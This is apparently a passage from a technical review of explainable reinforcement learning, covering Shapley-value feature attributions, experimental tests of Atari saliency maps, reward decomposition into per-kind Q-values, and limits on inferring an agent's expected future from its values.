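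Averaging behaviour or prediction scores across states doesn't give a general ranking of features. Beechey and colleagues prove that each feature's average score is exactly zero when states are weighted by how often the agent visits them. In Gridworld-A, for example, y scores −0.5 in the bottom row and +0.5 in the middle row, and these cancel in the average. Outcome scores need not cancel.

### What the agent would do without a feature

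All of these scores depend on an assumption about how the agent would act with less information than it has ever had. Retraining without the feature doesn't show this, because it would produce a different agent, which might never learn the task. Feeding the network a placeholder doesn't work either, because an ordinary agent has never learned that the placeholder means "unknown".

Beechey and colleagues therefore average over the states that the agent really visits and that match the visible features. They prove that, of all policies restricted to those features, the averaged policy is closest to the original in mean squared error. However, this method measures the information a feature carries, whether or not the network uses that feature. Suppose the car's network reads only the arrow and would choose at random without it. At the second junction, the arrow should then get an outcome score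 of 5 and the distance 0. The averaging method gives each of them 2.5, because in the states the car visits, "2 miles" always comes with a left arrow.

The SHAP package instead fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones, so a feature that the network ignores always gets an attribution of zero. However, it can combine a right arrow with "2 miles", a sign that the car never encounters, and the car's response to that sign may be meaningless.

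In the room where a key and a door always appear together, one network predicted from the key, one from the door and one from both, all equally well. The averaging method gives all three the same prediction scores, with the credit split evenly between key and door. This removes the disagreement between their saliency maps but also hides which objects each network uses.

The scores also depend on which states the agent visits. In Gridworld-B, x = 1 is enough to identify state 1 only because an optimal agent never enters the other open square in the left column below the goal. If the agent sometimes entered that square, x would get a different score in state 1, even if the agent's behavior in state 1 did not change.

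### Approximating the scores

Exact computation soon becomes impossible, especially for outcomes, where each combination of a feature set and a state is a separate problem of estimating a return. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, replace most of this work with trained networks. They call the method FastSVERL, and for outcomes it has three parts:

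- The first network receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the original agent's action probabilities. Many states look the same after masking, so the best it can do is predict their average, which is π_C.
- The second network estimates the return of an agent that acts on partial information in one chosen state and normally everywhere else. It takes the chosen state and the set of visible features as inputs, so a single network covers all combinations.
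- The third network learns to output the Shapley values of all features at once. A final correction makes them add up to the right total.

Behaviour and prediction scores don't need the second network, because no changed policy has to run in the environment.

Beechey and Şimşek checked the accuracy of all three parts in a Mastermind game with 8 features and 53 states, where they could compute exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for each part, although errors in the earlier networks made the later ones less accurate. In a version with 15 features and more than 100,000 states, they had exact answers only for behaviour and prediction. Outcome scores, the only kind that follows the agent's changed behaviour to its consequences, have therefore been checked for accuracy only in the smallest Mastermind game and a grid with seven squares.

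The largest game has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states. There the tests show only whether training converges, not whether the scores are correct. The networks for behaviour needed roughly a million updates each, with little difference between the games with 24 and 36 features. The results for outcomes are less reassuring. The second network has no fixed loss to converge to, so Beechey and Şimşek trained it for a set number of updates. The third network's final loss rose from 0.16 with 24 features to 0.76 with 36, while the corresponding loss for predictions stayed near 0.17.

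The behaviour scores look sensible for one position in the largest game. The recent guesses that narrow down the code score highest, and the empty rows score about zero. Beechey and Şimşek haven't tested whether such scores help people, and they call user studies an essential next step. Their experiments use short lists of meaningful features. An Atari frame has thousands of pixels, which would have to be grouped to make the scores readable.

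### Delayed effects without dates

SVERL-P improves on a map of the value function because it accounts for what happens after the agent acts without some of the information. If the agent takes a wrong turn that lowers its reward 50 steps later, the score includes that loss, reduced only by the discount factor. But the score is still a share of one total.

Suppose that the agent in the room with the apple and the key can't tell the two objects apart, but a label shows which side the key is on. With the label, the agent takes the key, for a return of 3.49. Without it, the agent picks a side at random and averages 3.245, so the label's score is the difference, 0.245. If the key were replaced with a coin that gives a reward of 3.49 immediately, the label would have the same score. The score therefore doesn't show whether the reward comes at once or after a ten-step walk to a door.

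Local SVERL-P also measures a feature's contribution only through its use in the state being explained. In Taxi, the passenger's destination gets a negative score before the pick-up, although the agent must know it later to earn its 20 points. The method hides the destination only in that one state, so the agent sees it again as soon as it moves to another. Hiding the destination in every state would count its later use, but would combine that with every other use along the way.

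The 2025 framework could in principle explain other outcomes, such as the next state or the immediate reward, but Beechey and colleagues develop it only for the expected return. They also caution that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms or the agent's internal reasoning. The rollouts they use to estimate returns contain every event from a wrong move to its eventual consequence, but SVERL-P keeps only the average return.

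## Do explanations read off saliency maps survive experiments?

In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Once the ball has cut a tunnel through the wall, it can bounce around behind the bricks and score many points. Several researchers have seen saliency maps highlight the tunnel and concluded that the agent aims for it. This would be a long-term strategy, with the agent placing its shots now for points that come much later. Atrey and colleagues tested this claim and two others by changing the game and computing the maps again.

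### Forty explanations and three tests

They began with a survey of how researchers use the maps. Of 90 papers that cited one of four kinds of saliency map, 11 used the maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour, making 46 claims between them. All 46 claims assumed that the agent was focusing on the bright areas. Forty also proposed an explanation of what the agent did, but only three came with any additional experimental evidence.

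Some explanations involve events well in the future. In the racing game Enduro, for example, Yang and colleagues took their maps to mean that the agent recognised the colours of dawn and was getting ready for the next race. The maps can show that the output is sensitive to the colour of the sky, but the researchers added the idea that the agent was preparing for a race. Other explanations are hard to test. According to one, the agent in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, had noticed a diver and mistaken it for an enemy. Atrey and colleagues point out that it is unclear what observation could prove this wrong.

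The three tested claims show that checking an explanation can take little work. Annasamy and Sycara suspected that their Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they put an extra pellet next to the route. The agent ignored it. In Space Invaders, they turned a triangular formation of ships upside down, and the agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. Rupprecht and colleagues suspected that their Seaquest agent had not learned to surface before its oxygen ran out. They let it play several games and found that it mostly died of suffocation. Only this last test concerns a consequence that builds up over many steps, and finding the failure took ordinary rollouts.

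### Changing the game instead of the picture

An Atari game stores its state internally, including where each object is and which bricks are left. At every step, the game draws an image from that state, the network uses the image to choose an action, and the action changes the state. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers control the state. They altered the state instead of the image, so the network received only images that the game could draw.

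They divide the possible changes into three kinds:

| Kind of change | Pixels | Game state | Concept under test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | adding noise too faint for a person to see |
| Semantics-preserving | change | change | same | mirroring the brick wall in Breakout |
| Fat-hand | change | change | change | moving the agent to a new position |

Most saliency methods distort the input, but testing claims about concepts calls for semantics-preserving changes. The argument is that if an agent has learned what a tunnel is, the map should highlight the tunnel wherever it appears.

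Atrey and colleagues also recommend splitting each claim into three parts: which objects are bright, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and what behaviour follows. In the Breakout claim, the bricks are bright, the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it moves the paddle to hit the ball there. Their three case studies use agents trained with A2C (advantage actor-critic) and a discount factor of 0.99. These agents have no memory of earlier frames. Atrey and colleagues computed gradient, blur and object-masking maps for every altered game.

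### The Breakout tunnel

The first study shifted the whole wall sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. The tunnel became dimmer on the saliency map when it moved left and brighter when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, so its distance from the tunnel might have been the cause. To check, Atrey and colleagues also moved the ball and paddle to the far left and mirrored the scene. The brightness still did not follow the tunnel, and depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

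This counts against the idea that the agent recognises tunnels in general. It may still aim at tunnels in the places where its own play usually creates them. An agent that always digs on one side doesn't need to learn what a tunnel on the other side looks like.

The study also compares maps with other maps, so it provides little evidence about the delayed part of the claim. Testing the strategy itself would require continuing the game from positions with and without a tunnel, counting how often the agent sends the ball through, and adding up the points it scores behind the wall.

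### The score display in Amidar

In Amidar, a game that resembles Pac-Man, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. On the agent's saliency maps, the score display was often as bright as the player's figure. One possible reason is that the agent had memorised a route. The game is deterministic, so the same moves always produce the same scores, and the agent could use the score to tell which move came next.

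Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number at similar intervals, fixed it at one value for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and let it fall. They ran 50 games of up to 1,000 steps for each change. The agent's total reward changed in all four cases, typically because the agent died early, while the score's brightness on the saliency map stayed close to its level in normal play.

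They then correlated the change in reward with the change in brightness:

| Change to the displayed score | Object-masking map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated reset to 0 | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random numbers | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed value | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Falling from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the highest of these correlations accounts for only about 8% of the variation. The paper's main text calls the object-masking correlations insignificant for all but one intervention, but by the p-values in its appendix, three of the four are significant. Neither claim about significance is strong evidence, and the small size of the correlations is more informative. The p-values match a calculation that treats about 1,000 steps as independent data points, but consecutive steps of a game are not independent. After an early death, the researchers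 also set the brightness to zero and carried the last reward forward, which changes both measures at once and may have produced some of the correlation.

The maps correctly showed that the score display influenced the agent, since changing the display disrupted the agent's play. But they could not show how the agent used the displayed number, or how much reward it would lose if the number was wrong.

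Of the three studies, this one comes closest to testing delayed effects, because it compares the maps with reward accumulated over as many as 1,000 steps. The display's brightness in the maps barely predicted how much reward was eventually lost. But the display was wrong throughout the game, so the study can't show which action led to a lost point or how much later the loss came.

### Enemy distance in Amidar

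Atrey and colleagues thought that enemies became brighter on the saliency maps as they approached the player. This suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies so it could avoid them. The researchers measured the distance and brightness of five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies closer and further away.

The impression was wrong for the object-masking maps. In normal play, the correlations between distance and brightness ranged from −0.298 to 0.119, with no consistent direction. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.063 to 0.039, and none was significant.

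The results for the blur maps in the appendix are less clear. In normal play, distance and brightness were negatively correlated for all five enemies, between −0.19 and −0.32, so closer enemies tended to be somewhat brighter. Atrey and colleagues' claim that these maps show no correlation is therefore too strong. When they moved the enemies, the correlation mostly disappeared. It remained significant only for the enemy with the most data, at −0.126, so there is little evidence that distance itself causes the brightness.

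People who watch a changing heat map can easily see a pattern that measurements do not confirm. This study tests that general weakness and has little to do with delay. It measured only the maps, so it doesn't test whether the agent avoids its enemies.

Huber and colleagues raise an objection that applies to all three studies. When a hypothesis fails, the map may have misrepresented the network, or a person may have misread an accurate map. Telling which happened requires tests of the maps that involve no human interpretation.

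### Do the maps depend on what the network learned?

One such test comes from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), a study of image classifiers. The test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, working back from the output layer towards the input, and computes a new map after each step. A map that hardly changes cannot be showing what the network has learned. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, did not. The study likened guided backpropagation to an edge detector, which needs no training.

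Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020) disputed this for agents in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* In Breakout and Seaquest, they found that guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most stable maps, and that contrast in the maps increased as agents became better trained. They judged this by eye, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison with randomised networks. Still, the maps helped them debug one Seaquest agent that was scoring over 3,000 points and showed no sign of a fault in its play. The map of its state-value stream was chaotic, which led them to two programming errors in that part of the network.

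One of their Seaquest agents had never learned to surface, yet its value map highlighted the oxygen bar when the submarine was out of air. The map correctly reflected that the network had connected low oxygen with the end of the game, but a reader could have mistaken it for evidence that the agent was managing its oxygen. Grad-CAM is supposed to explain a specific action, so Rosynski and colleagues expected it to highlight the fish that the submarine was chasing or avoiding, but they found no visible link between the maps and the actions.

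In their 2022 Atari benchmark, Huber and colleagues measured how much saliency maps depend on an agent's learned weights. They randomised DQN agents layer by layer and compared the maps for 1,000 states in each of four games. Most perturbation methods passed, with results comparable to those of the best gradient methods on classifiers. The exception was the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, whose maps changed little when the output layer was randomised, even though that layer most directly influences which action the agent chooses.

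To find the cause, they altered the method in two ways. Covering spots with black instead of blurring them made almost no difference, but scoring only the change in the chosen action, instead of in all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the learned weights.

A short calculation suggests why. Let h be the activity of the last hidden layer, Δh the change that a smudge causes in it, and W the weights of the output layer. The blur method's score is then

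½ ‖WΔh‖²

If the entries of W are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance σ², and there are m actions, the expected score is

½ mσ² ‖Δh‖²

A spot therefore tends to score high whenever blurring it disturbs the hidden layer, even if the output layer is untrained. A score for the chosen action alone uses one row of W and keeps the sign of the change, so random weights disrupt it much more.

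However, the test is easy to pass. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images that each contained several objects. One network learned to name the digit in the image and another learned to name the shape. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the network's answer, and both produced visibly different maps for a random network. Both methods therefore passed, and the paper concludes that the test may be too weak to rank them.

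For an agent, the test also cannot show whether a map separates near rewards from distant ones. Randomising the weights destroys everything the network has learned about both at once, so a map that merges the two can still pass.

### Do the highlighted regions matter?

The other part of the Atari benchmark is the test that uncovers a hidden frame, starting with the pixels that are brightest in the saliency map. A common alternative is to delete those pixels first and measure how much the output falls, but Huber and colleagues thought this was too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

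No method did well on every version of the test, even though each was tuned beforehand, with 4,918 combinations of settings tried in total. The Pac-Man scores below measure how quickly the Q-value recovered, and higher scores are better.

| Map | Frame hidden with black | Frame hidden with random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion with a black square | 3.08 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion with a grey square | 0.32 | 2.98 |
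| Random map | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Changing the square from black to grey made the best method in one column do worse than a random map, and the reverse happened in the other column. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, random maps narrowly beat all the originally tuned methods at recovering the advantage of the chosen action from a frame of noise. Some agents assigned a higher value to a completely hidden frame than to the original, which suggests that the networks had no sensible response to such pictures, the problem with distortions that Atrey and colleagues describe.

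Huber and colleagues conclude that no method can be used to answer the general question of which region mattered most for a decision, and that each can only be used to answer a narrower one. For example, black squares match the background in Pac-Man, so covering an object with black amounts to removing it, and the map shows which objects' presence affects the output.

The test also does not follow the game beyond the current frame. It records how the network's prediction recovers but does not check whether the agent later earns the predicted reward. Huber argues in his 2024 thesis that an evaluation should consider how an action fits into the agent's overall strategy, because any action may depend on rewards the agent expects later. The benchmark only partly meets this standard by measuring the state value and the advantage separately.

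### Measuring attention during training

Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for exploration, because the maps can suggest hypotheses that experiments then have to test. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this by taking measurements over the whole course of training instead of interpreting single frames.

The method adds up the saliency of all the pixels in an object, such as the ball or the bricks, and averages the result over a fixed set of frames. This gives each object a share of the agent's attention. Because the frames stay the same during training, any change in the shares must come from the network's weights. The main results use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides the network's output among the units of earlier layers, layer by layer, back to the pixels. The study repeats its key results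 with other kinds of saliency map.

In Breakout, it compared four learning algorithms, with ten agents each. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60% of the attention in agents trained with DQN and its relative QR-DQN, but only about 20% in agents trained with the actor-critic algorithms A2C and PPO. Judging by the maps, the DQN and QR-DQN agents would be more vulnerable to changes in the bricks. Changing the bricks' colour confirmed this. DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while A2C and PPO agents played as well as before. Changing the colour of the score display and the wall above it, which received little attention, had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

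A second experiment used two versions of Pong with two balls. In one, the second ball earned the agent nothing, while in the other, the agent received a reward each time its paddle hit that ball. Twenty trained agents from each version then faced 100 trials in which they could reach only one ball. They mostly went for the ball that had received more attention on the maps, and swapping the balls' colours made no difference. Agents that earned nothing from the second ball still gave it some attention and sometimes played it, which their scores alone would not have shown.

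The third experiment is harder to interpret. Agents controlling a simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a screen. They relied more on their sense of the arm's position than on vision, perhaps because the buttons never moved. Agents trained with moving buttons paid significantly more attention to the buttons, as expected if the first group had memorised the positions. But they scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the first group, so the difference in attention may partly reflect the difference in skill.

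These experiments address much of the criticism by Atrey and colleagues because they compare many agents and check the maps against behaviour. But the method requires someone to define the objects in advance, and relations such as distance and speed are difficult to label. Because a profile averages over frames, it also cannot explain why an agent made a particular move.

The word "trajectory" in the title refers to training, not to the delay between an action and its reward. A growing share of attention on the bricks shows that the network has come to rely on them over millions of training steps, but not whether the agent expects its points from the next brick or from a tunnel it will finish much later. The experiment that changes the bricks' colour measures reward over complete games, so it captures delayed losses but doesn't separate them from immediate ones.

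All these results come from agents that play Atari games or Pong or control a simulated arm. They do not show how well explanations read off saliency maps would hold up for much larger agents.

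## What does splitting predicted value by kind of reward reveal?

The berry in the room with the key was dark on the saliency map because its immediate reward and the later illness cancelled out. If the agent had predicted food and illness separately, a reader could have seen both effects. Reward decomposition trains agents to make separate predictions like these.

### One Q-value for each kind of reward

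The reward that an agent receives is often already a sum. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, gave the example of the strategy game Dota 2 in 2019. OpenAI's agent for that game learned from the total of more than ten kinds of reward, for things such as kills, deaths and net worth. Under reward decomposition, the agent receives the separate amounts as a list, or vector, and learns one Q-value for each kind. If R_c is the reward of kind c, then Q_c is the expected discounted sum of all future rewards of that kind, and

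R(s, a) = Σ R_c(s, a)

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where both sums run over the kinds of reward. The second line follows from the first by the same rule that lets a Q-value split by delay. A bar chart with one bar per kind can then show, for instance, whether a racing car swerved to get closer to the goal or to avoid hitting an obstacle.

Splitting predicted value by kind of reward requires naming the kinds first. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning*, noted that existing methods either needed prior knowledge of the environment or did without it and performed worse. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model that reads the reward function's code and returns a version with separate, named components. This only works if the code contains parts to separate. A chess agent that earns 1 point for winning and nothing before that has one kind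 of reward, so splitting its predicted value gives only the ordinary Q-value.

### Why the total must choose the next action

Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives the rewards r_c and arrives in state s′. It first finds the action a⁺ with the highest total Q-value in s′. Then it moves each component towards the reward it has just received plus the component's own prediction for a⁺:

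a⁺ = the action a′ that maximises Σ Q_c(s′, a′)

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

The step size α is between 0 and 1. Adding up these updates over all kinds of reward gives ordinary Q-learning, so the agent learns the same total value as it would without the split.

If each component's prediction is based on whichever next action earns the most of its own kind of reward, the predictions can add up to more than the agent can get. Suppose the agent is in a corridor one step outside the room with the apple and the key, and that the apple counts as food and the reward behind the door as treasure. Once inside, the agent will take the key, so going in is worth 0 in food and 0.9 × 3.49 = 3.14 in treasure. But if the food component's prediction is based on taking the apple, it predicts 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. The total becomes 5.84, even though the agent can take only the apple or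 the key. If the agent could instead end the episode in the corridor with a coin worth 4 points, this total would lead it to pass up the coin and get 3.14.

Russell and Zimdars (2003) had already described this problem in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, although they used decomposition for learning rather than explanation. They built an agent from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. A central arbitrator added up the subagents' Q-values for each action and chose the action with the highest sum. Some subagents needed only a small part of the state, which made their tasks easier. The whole agent learned the best policy if the subagents used SARSA, which learns from the action the agent actually takes next. It could perform worse if each subagent used ordinary Q-learning on its own rewards.

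Later work used separate Q-learning anyway because it sped up learning. The best-known example is the 2017 Hybrid Reward Architecture (HRA). A 2018 paper by Erwig and colleagues used reward decomposition for explanation, and Anderson, Dodge and colleagues drew on it in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019). Juozapaitis and colleagues worked out which learning rule such explanations need.

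SARSA's predictions include the random actions an agent sometimes takes to explore during training, so they can misrepresent what the finished agent will do. If the agent in the corridor took the apple one time in 20 during training, it would learn a food value of 0.135 for going in, although the finished agent never eats the apple. Anderson and colleagues traced a similar error to this cause in a small strategy game, where the agent predicted too much damage to friendly forts. Less exploration would not solve the problem, because an explanation also needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent learns those by trying them.

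The rule with a⁺ avoids both problems. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from earlier work on teams of agents and proved that every component converges to its correct value under the best policy. The proof covers agents that store a separate number for every state and action, but not neural networks, so the components a network learns can still be wrong.

### Comparing two actions

To explain why an agent prefers action a₁ to a₂, Juozapaitis and colleagues subtract the components one by one:

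Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason against it. Anything that raises the predicted value of both actions equally cancels out, like the gold star that added 2 points whichever object the agent took.

With ten or more kinds of reward, the list of differences is hard to take in. A minimal sufficient explanation shortens it to the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages. Suppose a delivery robot prefers the left of two corridors, which is better by 5 points for deliveries and by 2 for energy but worse by 4 for collisions. The 5 points for deliveries are enough to outweigh the 4 for collisions, so the explanation leaves out energy.

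The second half of the explanation lists the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. These critical disadvantages are the fewest whose total size is greater than the sum of the chosen advantages with the smallest one left out. Here the only chosen advantage is the +5, so that sum is 0 and the single disadvantage of −4 is enough. The robot goes left because the gain in deliveries is greater than the loss from collisions.

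Small changes to the example show how the method behaves:

| Differences | Critical advantages | Critical disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| +5, +2, −4 | +5 | −4 |
| +5, +2, −6 | +5, +2 | −6 |
| +5, +2, −3, −1 | +5 | −3 |
| +2.5, +2.5, +2, −4 | +2.5, +2.5 | −4 |

In the second row, the collisions are worse and the energy saving becomes necessary. The last two rows describe the same corridors as the first, but the designer has split collisions or deliveries into two kinds. The explanation then omits a minor disadvantage or needs two advantages instead of one, even though the robot's choice and its reasons haven't changed.

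### Faults in the agent's values

Juozapaitis and colleagues first tested the method in Cliffworld, a grid with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs. The grid is small enough to compute the correct components exactly. Agents that used the a⁺ rule or a version of SARSA learned components very close to the correct ones, but an HRA agent did not. When the HRA agent stood directly below the treasure, it walked into the wall until the episode ended. Its components showed that it avoided the treasure, which would have ended the episode, because the gold component predicted extra gold for every action that kept the episode going. The agent never collected that gold, because its other components favoured different actions.

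In the game Lunar Lander, the agent has to land a spacecraft. The designers had added shaping rewards, which are small rewards for intermediate progress, such as flying slowly and approaching the landing pad. When an agent that played well fired its main engine near the pad, the minimal sufficient explanation consisted of these shaping rewards, and the penalty for crashing hardly mattered. The same was true of most other decisions that Juozapaitis and colleagues examined.

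The agent may still have learned to take crashes into account. Each component estimates the reward from taking one action and then following the policy again. If the spacecraft can correct a late engine burn at the next step, it will probably land safely whether it fires the engine now or one step later, so the crash components for the two actions will be nearly equal. A whole series of bad moves can still lead to a large penalty, even if the differences at each step are small.

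The HRA agent in Lunar Lander predicted huge positive values for penalties, which can only be negative. Juozapaitis and colleagues traced this to Adam, the optimisation method they used for training, which produced small positive values early on. The agent then amplified the error by learning from its own predictions. They doubted that anyone would have noticed without separate components, since a total can be positive or negative.

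### A tool for designing agents

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of fault-finding into a method for developers. It also extends decomposition to actor-critic agents with continuous actions, such as choosing how hard to fire an engine. The critic outputs one value per kind of reward, and the actor learns from their weighted sum.

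The agents used a modified version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two Q-networks and uses the lower prediction to avoid overestimates. The comparison has to use the totals here too. If one network predicts 5 and 1 for two components and the other predicts 2 and 3, the totals are 6 and 5, and SAC uses 5. Taking the lower value of each component would give 2 + 1 = 3, which neither network predicted. With this correction and a method for balancing conflicts between the components during training, the agents slightly outperformed ordinary SAC on average over eight environments. A simpler version without these changes did significantly worse.

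MacGlashan and colleagues also measure how much each kind of reward influences a decision. They remove component i from the total and see how much the slope of the total with respect to the action changes:

I_i = λ ‖∇ₐQ − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ‖

Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, and λ is a step size. Since Q is a weighted sum, the slopes of Q and Q₋ᵢ differ by the weight of component i times its own slope, so I_i = λ|wᵢ| ‖∇ₐQᵢ‖. A component can therefore have a high value but no influence if the agent will receive that reward whatever it does. But the measure depends on the slopes of a learned critic, and these can be wrong even when the critic's predictions are accurate. It also covers only small changes to the action.

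Plotting influence over an episode can show when a different reward becomes dominant. In a game where a two-legged robot crosses obstacles, the reward for moving forward dominated except at two points. At the first, the robot was about to fall into a pit, and the penalty for falling became more important. At the second, it couldn't get past an obstacle and stood still to avoid falling.

Three examples show how developers might use the components:

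- **A missing input.** The Lunar Lander simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it pays the landing reward. The agent's prediction of that reward stayed flat during the wait, because its inputs didn't change and it couldn't tell how long it had been on the ground. Adding a timer to the inputs made the predictions much better.
- **A value with the wrong sign.** After learning to land, agents sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash penalty. MacGlashan and colleagues forced this component to stay negative, which made it easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agents learned.
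- **A penalty that prevents exploration.** Early in training, the walking robot mostly learned that it could fall, so it stood still. Raising the weight of the falling penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1 helped it start walking sooner.

The first example involves a delayed reward, and the bars alone weren't enough to find the fault. MacGlashan and colleagues also compared the predicted landing reward with the actual return at each step of an episode, then looked at how the simulator worked. They note that their decomposed version of SAC eventually learned both games without additional tuning, so the examples illustrate a way of working rather than a large gain in performance. Changing a weight in the sum doesn't show how an agent trained with that weight would behave, because every component still predicts reward under the current policy.

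### Comparing the agent's path with the expected one

A value component predicted under the current policy can fail to reveal a danger because the agent avoids it. For example, a robot might take a detour instead of passing a staircase. If it would also have passed the stairs safely, the predicted penalty for falling is about zero on both paths.

Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, use a different kind of prediction for such cases. They train influence predictors alongside the agent, one for each source of reward:

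U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the next action a′, and each predictor has its own, as in HRA, but the aim here is not to add up the agent's expected rewards. Because of the absolute value, a fall counts as a positive reward for the stairs predictor, so its output rises as the robot gets closer to the stairs. The output measures how strongly the stairs could affect the robot from its current position, whether or not the robot would go near them.

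When a user asks why the robot didn't go up, the method uses a simulator or a learned model of the environment to run the policy forward twice, once from the robot's action and once from going up. It then averages each predictor over the states on each path. If the stairs have more influence on the second path, the explanation is that going up leads past dangerous stairs.

The comparison shows that the paths differ in their distance from danger, but not that this difference made the robot choose the detour. A robot that went down only because the route was shorter could get the same explanation.

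Alabdulkarim and colleagues checked how well the predictors matched their agent in a small gridworld. They subtracted the negative predictor from the positive one and chose the action with the highest result, which matched the agent's action 72% of the time. In states where at least one predictor exceeded 0.1, the match rose to 83%. However, the predictors had a discount factor of 0.5, while the agent's was 0.99. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value for the agent and 0.1% for the predictors. If the predictors were accurate, any state above the 0.1 threshold was at most four actions from a goal or a hazard, so the 83% figure applies to nearby rewards. Running the policy forward partly makes up for this, because the average includes states late in each path, but the average doesn't show where on the path the influence was strongest.

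A second test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent had to gather materials and build tools to mine a diamond. Each of fifteen predictors tracked one achievement or group of achievements, this time with the agent's own discount factor of 0.95. The influence of an achievement rose until the agent completed it and then dropped, so a plot over time showed the order of the intermediate goals. Over nine runs, the combined predictors differed from the agent's own values by an average of about 3%. The totals agree well, but errors in separate predictors can cancel. The diamond was also worth 50 points and every other achievement at most 1, so the agreement is little evidence that the predictions for smaller rewards were accurate.

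### Safety rules outside the reward

Designers often keep safety rules out of the reward. They might train a warehouse robot to maximise deliveries while keeping collisions below a limit, or give it a second policy that takes over in dangerous situations. The reward then includes no penalty for collisions, so reward decomposition produces no bar for them.

Shefin, Rahman and colleagues addressed this in *xSRL* (2025) by training two critics for a fixed policy. One predicts future task reward and the other predicts future penalties for breaking safety rules. Both assume that the policy chooses all later actions, so they work like two reward components kept separate. The critics learn from a record of the agent's behaviour, so the method is post hoc and doesn't need access to the agent's network.

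xSRL groups similar states into the nodes of a graph and draws the agent's actions as arrows between them. Each node displays the average predicted reward and risk of its states. If the agent has a separate safety policy, each arrow also indicates whether that policy or the task policy made most of the decisions. A reader can follow the risk from node to node, which gives a rough order of events that a single set of bars lacks.

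The risk estimates are less accurate than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction gives an error of less than 33.5%, even when an attacker interferes with the agent. But for five versions of an agent in a navigation task, the errors in estimated risk range from 33.2% to 62.8%, and only the lowest is below 33.5%. The errors for task reward range from 25.6% to 39.2%.

Shefin and colleagues also used the risk critic to change the agent's actions. They first forced the agent to take harmful actions in states that the graph marked as risky. At an attack rate of 50%, its safety fell by about 72%. They then added a shield that replaced any action above a risk threshold with one from a safety policy, which made the agent much safer under the same attack. The attack confirms that mistakes in the marked states have serious consequences. To show that the critic had found the most dangerous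 states, they would also need to attack randomly chosen states, but their main comparison varies only the attack rate and the type of protection.

### Rewards of the same kind at different times

Splitting predicted value by kind of reward also makes saliency maps more specific. Anderson and colleagues trained a separate network for each of six kinds of reward and made maps for each. To make the maps, they changed a property of an object, for example by turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how much the prediction for each kind of reward changed. In the room with the key, this method would make the berry bright on both the food map and the illness map.

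The key and the coin would still look the same, because both bring treasure and each adds 3.49 to that component. A designer can separate such rewards by giving them different names, as with food and illness, but the bars still wouldn't show when the agent expects each one. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds this timing by splitting each component again by the step at which the agent expects the reward.

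## Can the future an agent expects be laid out step by step?

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that the Q-values an agent has learned don't generally contain enough information to work out when it expects its rewards. Researchers have therefore trained agents to predict their future in more detail, and some have looked for signs of such predictions inside ordinary trained networks.

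### Two routes with the same value

In Yau and colleagues' example, an agent moves up or down twice and receives a reward at the end, with no discounting.

| First move | Reward if it then goes up | Reward if it then goes down | Q-value of the first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Down | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The value of the starting state is 2 whether the agent expects to go up twice or down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that if an environment has more than one best policy, no post-hoc method can be guaranteed to recover the future the agent expects. Longer chains of such choices make the problem worse because more routes share the same value.

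The proof is narrower than this conclusion because it concerns only what a reader can infer from a single value. Someone with the whole table of Q-values and a map of the environment could follow the best action from state to state and see that a second "up" follows the first, leaving only the tie at the first move unresolved. Yau and colleagues also say they don't try to understand the agent's internal computations, so their proof leaves open whether those computations reveal more.

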